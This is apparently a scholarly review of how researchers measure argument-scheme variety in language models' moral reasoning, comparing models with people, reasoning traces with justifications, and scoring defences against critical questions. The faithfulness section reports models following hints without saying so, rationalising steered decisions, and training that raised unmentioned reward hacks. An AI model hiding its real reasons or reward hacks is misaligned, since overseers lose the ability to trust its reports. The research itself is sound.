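Researchers often divide entropy by its maximum to get a score between 0 and 1. The maximum depends on how many categories they choose to make available. With the same labels, the reasoning texts score about 0.43 if only the thirteen main schemes are counted and 0.27 if the fallback schemes are included. Normalised scores are therefore not comparable between studies that use different lists of schemes.

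### Within an answer, across answers, across models

Suppose two models each give advice on 30 school cases. The first always offers three arguments, one from consequences, one from a rule and one from fairness, and the argument from consequences is always the most prominent. The second offers only one argument per case, using each of the three kinds in ten cases. If a researcher labels every argument, both models have an effective number of 3. If the researcher labels only the most prominent argument in each text, as Henselmans and colleagues did, the first model scores 1 and the second 3, even though a teacher who asks once would get three kinds of argument from the first model and only one from the second.

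*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026) had four models write legal submissions, each containing several types of argument. In all four models, the most common opening argument was about the text of the law and the most common closing argument was about its purpose, so the submissions were similar in outline. But purpose was the main argument in 55% to 66% of submissions from three of the models and in only 36% of those from GPT-5.1, which relied on the text almost as often (35%). GPT-5.1 therefore looks the broadest of the four when measured by main argument, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 does when measured by the number of arguments per submission.

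Breadth across models is a third quantity, and it matters because people who consult different chatbots may still read the same argument. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured it with 195 New York Times debates, in which invited writers had answered questions such as whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. They gave the same questions to models from five developers and compared the main arguments of the essays. In the human essays, 65.3% of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% in the models' essays. On cleanliness, all five models defended basic hygiene but rejected the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar, and the others wrote about topics such as religious purification and the futility of control in suburban life.

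The 3.4% probably overstates how similar the models' arguments are. Kim and colleagues took several essays from each model but kept only one representative argument per model for this comparison, which leaves out whatever a model says only occasionally. The editors had also invited the human writers, presumably hoping they would disagree. Still, these two factors don't easily explain so large a gap, and it reappeared in longer essays from the *Boston Review* (78.6% for people, 18.4% for models). Even among essays that shared a main argument, 41.0% of people's supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

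Kim and colleagues compared the content of the arguments, whereas a scheme label describes only their form. The essays on suburban control and on religious ritual might well get the same scheme label. A model's arguments could therefore vary in content but use few schemes, or use many schemes but have similar content.

### The human debates in EthiX

The obvious human figure to compare with 1.9 comes from Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues' EthiX dataset, which has 686 human-labelled arguments from online debates.

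| Scheme | Human arguments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, positive and negative | 174 | 25% |
| Example | 120 | 17% |
| Values | 118 | 17% |
| Cause to effect | 87 | 13% |
| Expert opinion | 81 | 12% |
| Alternatives | 56 | 8% |
| Analogy | 50 | 7% |

The effective number of schemes is 6.0, or 7.4 if positive and negative consequences count separately. Example, expert opinion and analogy, three of the schemes that almost never came first in the models' texts, together make up 37%. The two datasets differ in too many respects for these figures to show that people argue in three times as many ways as models do.

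First, the lists of categories differ. EthiX has no label for value-based practical reasoning. If coders relabelled the human arguments with the thirteen schemes, many of those under values and consequences might move to that one label. If all 292 did, the largest class would have 43% of the arguments, and the effective number would fall to about 4. That assumption is extreme, and the human figure would still be twice the models', but the original gap in the effective number would shrink by about half.

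The restriction to the eight most common schemes works in the other direction, because keeping the rarer ones would have raised the effective number.

The questions also differ in kind, and public debates leave more room for experts and examples than private dilemmas do. One EthiX question is whether to legalise euthanasia, while a MoralChoice scenario in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) is about whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide. Some EthiX questions, such as whether people have free will or whether moral properties are natural properties, aren't about what anyone should do, so practical reasoning would be out of place.

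Even among people, the use of a scheme depends on the setting. *Comparing and Modeling Argumentation in German Political Communication across Arenas* (2026) found that appeals to expertise during the Covid pandemic played a bigger role in press conferences than in parliamentary committees. This may be surprising, since committee members know the subject. A model's near-zero rate of arguments from expert opinion in private dilemmas therefore can't be judged against people's 12% in public debates.

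Labelling differed as well. Each short contribution in EthiX has its own label. An example that supports a claim about consequences is usually a separate contribution, so it is counted separately. A model's answer would contain both the claim and the example but have only one label, which probably wouldn't reflect the example.

Finally, contributors to Kialo, the debate site behind EthiX, can see what others have written, so they have little reason to repeat an argument. The annotators also left out some near-duplicates. The models answered 200 times each without seeing their other answers or one another's. Two hundred people answering separately would also repeat one another, so this difference alone could account for much of the gap between 6.0 and 1.9.

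### People and models on the same questions

Studies that give people and models the same questions avoid some of these problems. The studies below compare values, main arguments, types of reply and moral considerations, but none uses Walton's full list.

The largest study is *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* by Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025). They took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge whether someone behaved badly, along with the users' judgements and reasons. Ten models judged reworded versions of the same dilemmas, once for each human judgement. A classifier then extracted the values from every explanation, and the researchers grouped these values into 60 categories.

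Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of the people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the people's. Calculated from the published shares, the effective number of values is about 10 for the models. For people it is between 37 and 46, depending on how the less common values are distributed.

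Russo and colleagues also calculated normalised entropy for each dilemma separately and found a much smaller gap (0.57 for people and 0.46 for models). So people are only somewhat more varied than models about any one dilemma. The bigger difference is that people bring up different values in different dilemmas, while models return to autonomy, care and well-being in all of them. Reporting only one of these two measures could make the gap seem either modest or fourfold.

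The prompts may explain part of this narrowness. The basic prompt told each model to be "an impartial moral evaluator" and to explain itself concisely. The Reddit users weren't given that role, and a person trying to be impartial might also talk more about autonomy and less about convenience. The models, which include GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old by now. When the researchers instead gave the models sets of values sampled from human answers on the same topic, the top ten values' share of mentions fell to 51.3%. That is unsurprising, since the prompt supplied the values, but it shows that the models could argue from them.

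In *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) compared kinds of argument more directly, though in politics. They collected 97 personal attacks from American presidential debates, each with the candidate's reply, and had five models reply to the same attacks. One human expert and two models sorted the replies into three types. A rebuttal gives evidence that the accusation is false, an undercutter denies that the accusation supports the conclusion, and a counterattack attacks the opponent's character. The table shows the study's percentages for models without a persona, and the last column is calculated from them.

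| | Rebuttal | Undercutter | Counterattack | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 59 | 9 | 32 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 57 | 19 | 24 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 61 | 27 | 12 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70 | 27 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Grok 4.1 | 72 | 5 | 23 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75 | 12 | 13 | 1.7 |

Gajewska and colleagues emphasise that the models counterattacked about half as often as the candidates. Measured by effective number, however, two of the five models were at least as varied as the candidates. Gemini 2.5 is as varied as the candidates, but it uses three times as many undercutters and far fewer counterattacks. About a fifth of its replies would have to change type to match the candidates' mix. The effective number doesn't reflect this difference because it ignores which category has which share. A study of repertoires should therefore report how far the shares differ from people's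 as well as how evenly they are spread.

The researchers also gave the models a Wikipedia biography of the candidate under attack and asked them to speak as that candidate. The average share of rebuttals rose from 67% to 76%, undercutters fell from 18% to 7%, and counterattacks hardly changed. Overall, giving the models a character made their replies more uniform.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that models have few moral considerations to offer. It uses MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points a good answer should cover. Earlier tests scored models' ordinary answers against these lists, but Zhu and Lazar had the models write their own lists. On 100 cases, the lists of three leading models contained 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, while the same models' ordinary answers had scored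 68% to 72%. The difference was even larger for small models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54% with its ordinary answers and 86% with its lists.

In a second comparison, Zhu and Lazar counted the points that only the models or only the philosophers made. Eleven models made 5,748 points that the philosophers had left out and left out 2,542 that the philosophers had made, a ratio of 2.26. Zhu and Lazar had chosen cases in which the philosophers seemed to have the most to add.

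However, most of the models' surplus is not about what makes an act right or wrong.

| Kind of point | Only in the philosophers' lists | Only in the models' lists |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Role obligations or boundaries | 176 | 173 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Epistemic humility | 285 | 829 |

The last two rows contain about 80% of the surplus. They include advice such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, presenting the dilemma in a balanced way and separating facts from assumptions. In the first three rows the ratio is only about 1.1. So the models roughly matched the philosophers on moral considerations but far exceeded them in advice about how to deliberate. Zhu and Lazar note that some readers may not count such advice as a moral consideration.

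This result fits with the narrow repertoire in open answers if models can produce many considerations but give only a few when asked for a view. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they told the models to write essays that differed as much as possible. The share of unique main arguments rose from 3.4% to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model. But each model still covered only 50% to 55% of the distinct arguments that people had made, and many of its new arguments matched none of the human writers' arguments.

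Kim and colleagues also compared the supporting points in the essays. People more often named a specific case, such as Hurricane Sandy in a debate on flood protection. Models more often appealed to unnamed research, as when Claude claimed that "research indicates" lower reoffending among sex offenders. Naming a case is close to an argument from example, and citing research is close to an argument from expert opinion, though unnamed research leaves open the critical question of who the expert is. Since models evidently do appeal to expertise on policy questions, the near absence of that scheme in the MoralChoice dilemmas is at least partly due to the dilemmas themselves.

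Two other comparisons between models and people are weaker than they look. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models rate violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people do, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The study collected only ratings, so it can suggest but not show that models' arguments seldom appeal to loyalty. Kasat and colleagues contrast the 86% of model answers at Kohlberg's top two stages with a typical human figure of about 20%. The human figure comes from rough developmental norms, which put half of adults at stage four, rather than from people who answered the same six dilemmas. People might well score higher too if they were asked to write out a considered answer to a famous philosophical problem.

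### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

People and models would have to answer the same dilemmas with the same instructions, including any role such as adviser or impartial judge. Their answers should be of similar length, because longer texts have room for more arguments. Nobody should see anyone else's answer, and the human participants would have to write without help from a chatbot, which is now difficult to ensure online. Coders should then label each argument using the same list of schemes, without knowing who wrote it. Models' prose is often recognisable, so it would help if someone first reduced each argument to its premises and conclusion in plain words.

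Sample sizes must also match, because a larger sample will usually contain more of the rare schemes. Kim and colleagues dealt with this by calculating how many arguments would be unique in samples of equal size, and the same method works for counting schemes.

The harder choice is what to compare a model with. A single person is the natural comparison for testing whether the model argues habitually, since people have habits too. A crowd is better if the worry is that millions of users will get the same argument from a chatbot when they would once have asked different friends. A study could make both comparisons with 100 dilemmas, 50 people who each answer 20 of them, and five models that each answer every dilemma ten times. Each dilemma would then have ten human answers and ten from each model.

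| Comparison | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Habits of one speaker | One person's answers to 20 dilemmas | One model's answers to the same 20, one each |
| Variety on one dilemma | Ten people's answers | Ten answers from one model |
| Variety across sources | Five people's answers to one dilemma | One answer from each of the five models |

If individual people also had an effective number near 2 on these dilemmas, the models' narrowness would not be unusual for a single speaker. Any difference between people and models would then have to appear in the second and third rows. For example, ten people might give the teacher four kinds of reason for sparing the pupil, while ten answers from one model might all contain the same kind.

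## Comparing reasoning before the verdict with justification after it

A model that writes a reasoning trace argues about a dilemma twice, once before its verdict and once in the justification that the reader sees. In the scholarship case, the trace might contain this:

> The teacher values education, and her goal is for the pupil to learn to write honestly. A private talk and a second essay would achieve that. The pupil would also lose her scholarship if the teacher reported her.

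The justification might be shorter:

> Don't report her. A report would end the scholarship, and she would probably have to leave the school.

A judge would probably label the reasoning before the verdict as value-based practical reasoning and the justification after it as argument from consequences. Anyone who read only the justification would miss the goal and the value. If models often change their arguments like this, a repertoire based on justifications alone will misrepresent how they argue before the verdict. Researchers therefore need to label both texts and compare the labels for each dilemma.

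### Counting the changes

A transition table has a row for each scheme in the reasoning and a column for each scheme in the justification, and each cell gives the number of dilemmas with that combination. The table shows more than separate lists of each scheme's share in the reasoning and in the justification, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in those shares.

Henselmans and colleagues labelled 1,600 such pairs, 200 from each of eight models. Their published percentages are precise enough to recover the main counts:

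| | Value-based practical reasoning in the justification | Another scheme in the justification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-based practical reasoning before the verdict | 934 | 221 | 1,155 |
| Another scheme before the verdict | 131 | 314 | 445 |
| Total | 1,065 | 535 | 1,600 |

Of the 1,155 reasoning texts labelled as value-based practical reasoning, 934 (80.9%) were followed by a justification with the same label. Of the 445 reasoning texts with other schemes, 225 (50.6%) had the same scheme in the justification. Overall, the label stayed the same in 72% of pairs.

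Value-based practical reasoning lost 221 texts and gained 131, so its share fell by 5.6 percentage points. Arguments from consequences rose from 132 to 256, a gain of 7.8 points. Slippery slope arguments, which also predict bad results, rose from 5 to 15. No other scheme changed significantly.

At least 87 pairs changed from value-based practical reasoning before the verdict to argument from consequences after it, and at most 52 changed the opposite way. The minimum of 87 is the 176 pairs in which only the justification was labelled an argument from consequences, minus the 89 pairs that changed from one scheme to another without involving value-based practical reasoning.

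Henselmans and colleagues describe value-based practical reasoning as by far the most stable scheme, but much of that stability comes from its frequency. It accounts for 67% of the justifications, so a reasoning text with that label would match a randomly chosen justification 67% of the time. A reasoning text labelled argument from consequences would match only 16% of the time by chance, and the label stayed the same in 60.6% of cases. Corrected for chance as in kappa, retention is 0.43 for value-based practical reasoning and 0.53 for argument from consequences.

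Agreement between the two texts ranged from 58% for Llama 3.3 to 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama's figure is unreliable because the software often treated its whole response as reasoning. Mistral Large (66.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (62.5%) were also low, while the other five were between 77% and 79.5%.

### Why justifications might favour consequences

Henselmans and colleagues call the shift "rhetorical recoding". They suggest that when a model presents its judgment to a reader, it recasts the content in whichever scheme is easiest to defend in a short text. An appeal to consequences involves particular people and outcomes, so it sounds more like an argument than a statement of values does.

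The models may plausibly choose the most defensible scheme for their justifications, but the study doesn't test this directly, and their defences scored about equally well whichever scheme they used. Shortening could also produce the shift, since for most of the models the reasoning was 1.5 to 5 times as long as the justification. When shortening the trace about the pupil, a writer might well keep the lost scholarship and drop the teacher's goal, which the reader can guess.

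Claude's results could help separate the two explanations, because its "reasoning" in this study is a provider's summary only 0.6 times as long as the justification. If Claude's justifications also shift towards consequences, shortening can't be the whole explanation.

The paper warns that a benchmark based only on justifications could overstate how much consequentialist reasoning models do. This concern is reasonable for the count of schemes, but a shift of eight points between schemes doesn't show an equal shift between moral theories, because a scheme isn't a moral theory.

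### Reasoning first or deciding first

The trolley study is closer to a comparison of moral theories, and it found a shift in the same direction. Samway and colleagues report an average consequence-duty gap of 0.052 when the models reasoned first and 0.230 when they decided first. Consequentialist rationales therefore made up about 53% of the total when the models reasoned first and about 62% when they decided first.

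The reasoning before the decision is close to balanced, with a gap of 0.052 slightly on the consequentialist side, although the abstract describes it as favouring deontological principles. The evidence supports only the claim that this reasoning is less consequentialist than the explanation after the decision. The difference appeared in all four demographic categories, ranging from 0.14 to 0.22, so it doesn't depend on the age dilemmas that raise the overall average.

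However, the order changed the models' decisions as well as their reasons. On a scale from 0 (always save the smaller group) to 1 (always save the larger), the models averaged 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. The explanations written after a decision therefore defend partly different choices from the ones reached by reasoning first. A choice to save one doctor over five criminals can't be justified by the number of lives saved. The explanation might instead cite the doctor's future contribution, which counts as consequentialist, or the criminals' wrongdoing, which counts as deontological. Comparing only the dilemmas in which a model made the same choice in both orders would remove this problem. Henselmans and colleagues avoid it because the two texts they compare come from a single response, which usually has one verdict.

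The comparison also calls for caution because changing the heading from "Scratchpad" to "Reasoning" could have affected the style of the text, and because the human check of the judge covered only reasoning written before the decision. Text written before a decision is also not always less consequentialist. In five of six pairs, a reasoning model's trace had a higher gap than the scratchpad of a similar model without a separate trace.

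Samway and colleagues also found that models whose rationales before the decision more often mentioned saving the most lives, or treating everyone as equals, tended to save the larger group more often. These correlations were generally weaker for explanations written after the decision. The researchers take this as a sign that reasoning before the decision is more faithful, though they acknowledge that it can't establish causality. The correlations are also between models' averages, so a model could mention numbers often and save the larger group often even if the two were barely related in any particular dilemma.

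The Reddit study is separate evidence that order affects verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that 22.8% of verdicts changed when models had to explain themselves before giving a verdict instead of after it. The change ranged from 13% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 30% for Qwen 2.5. Repeating the original prompt changed about 8% of verdicts, but it would probably have changed more on the posts used in the order experiment alone. Those posts included equal numbers from four verdict categories, so half of them had verdicts that blamed everyone or no one, which are the least stable.

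### How much could be labelling error

Suppose a model always used the same scheme in both texts, and the judge labelled each text correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Both labels would be right in 81% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9). Both would be wrong in 1%, and some of those might match. So 18% to 19% of pairs would seem to change scheme although none did.

If the judge's accuracy were 85%, both labels would be right in 72% of pairs, which is the agreement that Henselmans and colleagues found. Nobody has measured the judge's accuracy on these texts, so labelling error could account for nearly all of the disagreement. The results for five models from different developers were all between 77% and 79.5%, which would also be expected if the judge's accuracy limited the results.

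Randomly pairing the reasoning and justification labels would produce about 50% agreement, so the observed 72% corresponds to a kappa of 0.45. Two people who labelled the same arguments in EthiX reached a kappa of 0.523. One judge's labels for two different texts thus agreed almost as well as two people's labels for a single text, although EthiX used different texts and schemes.

However, the judge's errors are probably not independent, because it reads two texts about the same dilemma, often with the same phrases in them. If it mistakes an appeal to a duty for an appeal to a value in the trace, it may do the same in the justification. Such shared errors make the labels agree more often, so a judge with 85% accuracy might produce much less disagreement than calculated.

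The shift towards consequences is harder to explain by the judge's errors. If the judge made the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates on both texts, those mistakes would change labels in both directions but leave the expected shares equal. But 176 pairs gained the label "consequences" and only 52 lost it, a difference far too large to be chance.

Error could still produce the shift if the judge's error rates differed between the two kinds of text. For example, if arguments from consequences really made up 12% of both, the judge could still measure different shares in each.

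| | Reasoning | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| True share of consequences | 12% | 12% |
| Of these, correctly labelled | 50% | 90% |
| Other arguments mislabelled as consequences | 2.5% | 6% |
| Reported share | 8% | 16% |

Such a difference is possible because a long trace usually mentions some goal or value, which could make the judge miss an argument about outcomes. The judge would recognise the same argument more easily in a short justification. The figures in the table are invented, but they show that the reported share could double even if the models' arguments stayed the same.

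Henselmans and colleagues don't report labelling the same text twice, which would show how much of the disagreement between reasoning and justification is random. The labels for reasoning and justification agreed 72% of the time. If repeated labels for one text agreed only 75% of the time, random error could explain most of the disagreement, but if they agreed 95% of the time, it could explain only a small part.

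A judge can make the same mistake every time, so repeating the labeling wouldn't rule out the error rates in the table. To rule them out, people would have to label a sample of both kinds of text without knowing which was which. Researchers could also shorten the traces to the length of the justifications while keeping the main argument, then label them again. If the share of arguments from consequences then rose from 8% to 16%, length would be the likely cause.

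It would also help to have each model write a second justification for the same verdict, since a model might use a different scheme the second time only because its output varies. If two justifications differ as often as a trace and a justification do, that variation could explain the changes without any effect of moving from private reasoning to public defence.

### Whether the trace shows how the model decided

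Better labels would make the comparison between the two texts more reliable, but they wouldn't show that the trace is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects the factors behind the verdict.

In a common test, researchers add a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) used this test on models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which often didn't mention the hint. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, applied it to 12 open-weight models and searched the trace and the answer separately for words related to the hint. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

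| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The traces contained information that the answers lacked. But in most of the cases that Young examined from the models with the largest gaps, the answer was just a letter, with no reasons given. The 55.4% is therefore a poor guide to how often a full moral justification omits something. The 11.8% is more troubling for anyone who relies on traces, because in those cases the hint apparently changed the answer without appearing in either text. The keyword search may, however, have missed paraphrased mentions of the hint in some of these cases.

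One of Young's examples is closer to a moral justification. Given a medical question about diabetic patients with catheters, DeepSeek R1 noted in its trace that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported one option. It then defended the hinted option in its answer by saying that these patients produce more dilute urine, a reason absent from the trace. Classifying the two arguments by scheme might not reveal this change, because both are causal explanations.

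Other researchers look for the decision in the model's internal activity by training a small classifier on it, called a probe. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes predict whether a model would use a tool before it wrote any reasoning. When they altered the internal activity to reverse the decision, the model often wrote reasoning that rationalised the new decision instead of arguing against it.

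The result depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the final answer was detectable especially early on easy recall questions, while difficult multi-step questions showed more genuine reasoning. The trace also changed direction mostly in responses where the probe showed a large change in the model's expected answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the trace ends, and that the remaining steps don't affect it. If this also happens in moral dilemmas, the later part of a trace is a justification, and researchers should label the parts before and after that step separately.

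None of these probing studies used moral dilemmas. According to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can choose between reporting a pupil and sparing her without writing anything first, so moral traces may be less faithful than traces for hard mathematics. Still, the experiments on order suggest that writing the reasons first affects some verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that when the traces showed rechecking under all three prompts, the verdicts agreed across prompts 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when there was no rechecking. The traces therefore seem to contain some information about how difficult the dilemma was for the model, even if they don't give its real reasons.

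A more direct test is to change the trace or the dilemma and see whether the verdict changes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a trace necessary if altering it changes the answer, and uses this to distinguish reasoning from rationalisation. A trace can match the verdict without being necessary, because the model may have answered directly from the prompt. *Position* (2026) describes a test that alters the factor given as decisive in the trace. If the reason given for the teacher to stay silent is that a report would end the scholarship, a researcher could change the case so that the pupil would lose only one mark. If the model still recommends silence, the scholarship probably wasn't decisive. It may still have mattered, because the teacher's wish to educate the pupil could be enough on its own to support the same verdict.

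Training can also make traces less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, which describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Over the run, the share of reward hacks (shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant.

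Outsiders can't apply these tests to the full trace when a provider encrypts or summarises it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the summaries shown for Claude models contain only a fraction of the hidden reasoning and can miss its substance, so some apparent changes of scheme may come from the summary. The safest figures in the study by Henselmans and colleagues are for the four models with full traces in a separate channel: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. For these models, the labels for the trace and the later justification agreed in about 78% of pairs. At most about 22% therefore show a change of scheme that a summary can't explain, and labelling error may account for some of those.

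## Testing the arguments with critical questions

An argument's label doesn't show whether the model can defend it, so after labelling the arguments, Henselmans and colleagues asked the models the matching critical questions and scored their answers. For example, two models might both tell the teacher to spare the scholarship pupil because a report would force her out of the school, and their arguments would get the same label. If the teacher asks why the pupil would have to leave, one model might defend its argument by explaining that the family probably can't pay the fees, while the other just repeats how bad leaving would be.

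Testing arguments with critical questions doesn't require an agreed right answer to the dilemma. A benchmark that scores verdicts has to settle in advance whether the teacher should report the pupil. Here, a model that recommends reporting and a model that recommends leniency can both get full marks if they answer the questions well. People still have to agree on what makes an answer to a critical question good, and much of the disagreement about the results is over that standard.

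### From scheme to score

After labelling a text, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrites the scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma, without adding any facts. For example, "What evidence supports the prediction?" might become "What evidence is there that the pupil would have to leave the school?" The model that wrote the text then answers all the questions as its defence. Each model does this twice per dilemma, once for the reasoning before its verdict and once for its justification.

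Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score every defence separately. They use three criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier's textbook *A Practical Study of Argument*:

- Acceptability: is it reasonable to believe the claims in the answer?
- Relevance: do the claims bear on the conclusion?
- Grounds: do the claims together give enough reason to accept the conclusion?

An answer can be believable and relevant but still provide too little support. An answer that fails on relevance also fails on sufficiency, because claims that have no bearing on a conclusion can't be sufficient grounds for it. Each answer gets a score of 1 (not met), 2 (partly met) or 3 (fully met) on each criterion.

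The judges also score the defence as a whole. Here acceptability means that the defence describes the dilemma and the earlier arguments faithfully, and relevance means that its supporting arguments bear on the points they are meant to support. Sufficiency replaces grounds and means that the answers together adequately address the questions. A fourth score, commitment stability, records whether the model kept to one position. Henselmans and colleagues leave it out of the quality scores because changing position after a good objection can be reasonable.

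The study converts the scores 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 0.5 and 1 and averages them. It also counts a defence as a failure if any one answer, or the defence as a whole, gets the lowest score on any criterion.

### Questioning the advice to the teacher

The advice to spare the pupil is an argument from consequences, a scheme with three standard critical questions. The table gives a strong and a weak answer to each question, with invented but plausible scores for acceptability, relevance and grounds, in that order.

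| Question | Strong answer | Scores | Weak answer | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that the pupil would have to leave? | She would certainly lose the scholarship. Whether she then has to leave depends on whether her family can pay, which the teacher doesn't know. Even a moderate risk is too high a price for a few copied paragraphs when a second essay would do. | 3, 3, 3 | She is certain to leave, because no scholarship pupil can ever pay the fees. | 1, 3, 2 |
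| What evidence is there for this? | Many scholarships go to pupils who need the money, so her family may well rely on it. That is thin evidence, and the teacher should find out about hardship funds before she decides. | 3, 3, 2 | Leaving a school is painful, and she would miss her friends. | 3, 1, 1 |
| Would keeping quiet also have bad consequences? | Yes. Classmates may conclude that copying is safe. But the pupil gets no mark for the copied essay and has to write another, so they will see that she gained nothing. | 3, 3, 3 | There might perhaps be some effect on classmates, and a report could sometimes be better. It depends. | 3, 3, 1 |

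The first weak answer overstates its case. The second is true but gives no evidence that she would have to leave. The third concedes a problem but doesn't address it. The defence as a whole would also fail on sufficiency, and would probably get a middling score for commitment because the last answer weakens the advice without withdrawing it.

The strong answers average 0.94 after conversion and the weak ones 0.50. Every weak answer fails at least one criterion but still gets credit for being believable or on topic. A poor defence can therefore average 0.50, although Henselmans and colleagues take 0.5 to mean that a defence at least partly meets the challenge.

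### How well the models defended themselves

In the study, two judges each scored 3,389 defences, giving 6,778 scored cells. About 18.2% of these cells contained at least one failure. A typical defence answered about six questions, so each judge gave it around 20 scores, any of which could make it a failure.

| Model | Average score | Sufficiency | Some failure | Judges disagreed about a failure |
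|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (justifications only) | 0.89 | 0.61 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 11.3% | 4.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 0.56 | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 54.8% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 0.55 | 4.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.52 | 10.3% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Large | 0.74 | 0.49 | 12.8% | 4.5% |
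| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 50.6% | 30.3% |

All nine averages are well above 0.5, partly because relevance makes up a third of each average and fewer than 0.5% of any model's defences failed on it. Without relevance, Gemini's average would fall from 0.75 to about 0.65. Most models' sufficiency scores are close to 0.5, so the judges typically found that a defence only partly dealt with the questions. The models stayed on topic and made believable claims, but they often gave too little reason to accept the conclusion.

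Claude and Llama account for about two thirds of all failures. Among the other seven models, about 8% of scorings contained a failure. Llama's failures are partly due to the software, which often treated the model's whole response as reasoning, so the judges scored that mistake along with the model's argument.

Claude's figure is harder to interpret because Claude also chose the schemes, wrote the questions and served as one of the two judges. Favouring its own work would have raised its scores, so that can't explain the failures. GPT-5.4 judged Claude's defences insufficient at about the same rate as Claude did. Claude's defences are therefore probably weak by the study's criteria. The exact figure is less certain, because the judges disagreed about at least one failing score in 29% of the defences and a human reviewer had to decide.

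Claude and DeepSeek have the same average score, although Claude failed more than ten times as often. Claude's individual claims were among the most acceptable, which raised its average despite its very low sufficiency. Someone choosing a model to advise teachers would learn little from the average alone.

The judges agreed about what had failed in 89.6% of defences across all models. Since most defences contain no failure, two judges would often agree by chance. If each found failures in 18.2% of defences, chance agreement would be about 70% and kappa about 0.65, which is reasonably good. But this figure only measures agreement on what failed and what passed. Most differences between the models' averages depend on whether a criterion was partly or fully met, and the study doesn't report how often the judges agreed on that. The human reviewer also saw only the disputed defences, so would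 have missed any error that both judges made.

### Hedging and failure

Length doesn't explain the failures. Defences with low scores for grounds had a median of 738 words, compared with 767 for those with high scores. The low-scoring defences contained more words such as "might", "perhaps" and "could", about 13 per thousand words compared with 9 in the rest. Phrases of personal doubt, such as "I think" or "unclear", appeared in 27% of them and 19% of the others. For sufficiency, the figures were 34% and 17%.

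Only 2.1% of scorings gave the lowest mark for commitment, which meant that the model had contradicted or abandoned its original argument. All of these also failed on sufficiency, but they made up only about an eighth of the failures on grounds. More often, a model kept its recommendation and weakened the claim under challenge, as in the third weak answer to the teacher. Claude expressed personal doubt in 35% of its defences, twice the rate of the other models.

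It is unclear how much of this is a fault in the arguments. "Could" and "may" don't always express doubt, and an answer should state the uncertainty when the model has no information on whether the family can pay. The judges may also have marked down cautious wording even where the reasons were good. Researchers could test this by adding or removing words like "perhaps" in strong answers, without changing the reasons, and having the judges score them again.

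### Why reasoning was easier to defend

The reasoning before the verdict scored higher than the polished justification on every criterion except the relevance of individual answers, where scores were already close to the maximum. The advantage was consistent across models but small, averaging 0.035 for the acceptability of individual answers and 0.027 for grounds. An advantage of 0.03 is equivalent to raising about one score in 17 by a single step, for instance from "partly met" to "fully met".

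One explanation from Henselmans and colleagues is that models may leave difficulties and trade-offs out of text meant for users, which makes the justification harder to defend. For example, a trace might already cover whether classmates will think copying is safe, while the justification mentions only the scholarship.

The other explanation is that the models had more text when they defended their reasoning. Models usually can't see their earlier traces, so the researchers pasted the trace back into the conversation, where the justification was also visible. When models defended their justification, they had only the justification. The extra text could have helped them answer questions about their reasoning even if the original reasoning was no better than the justification.

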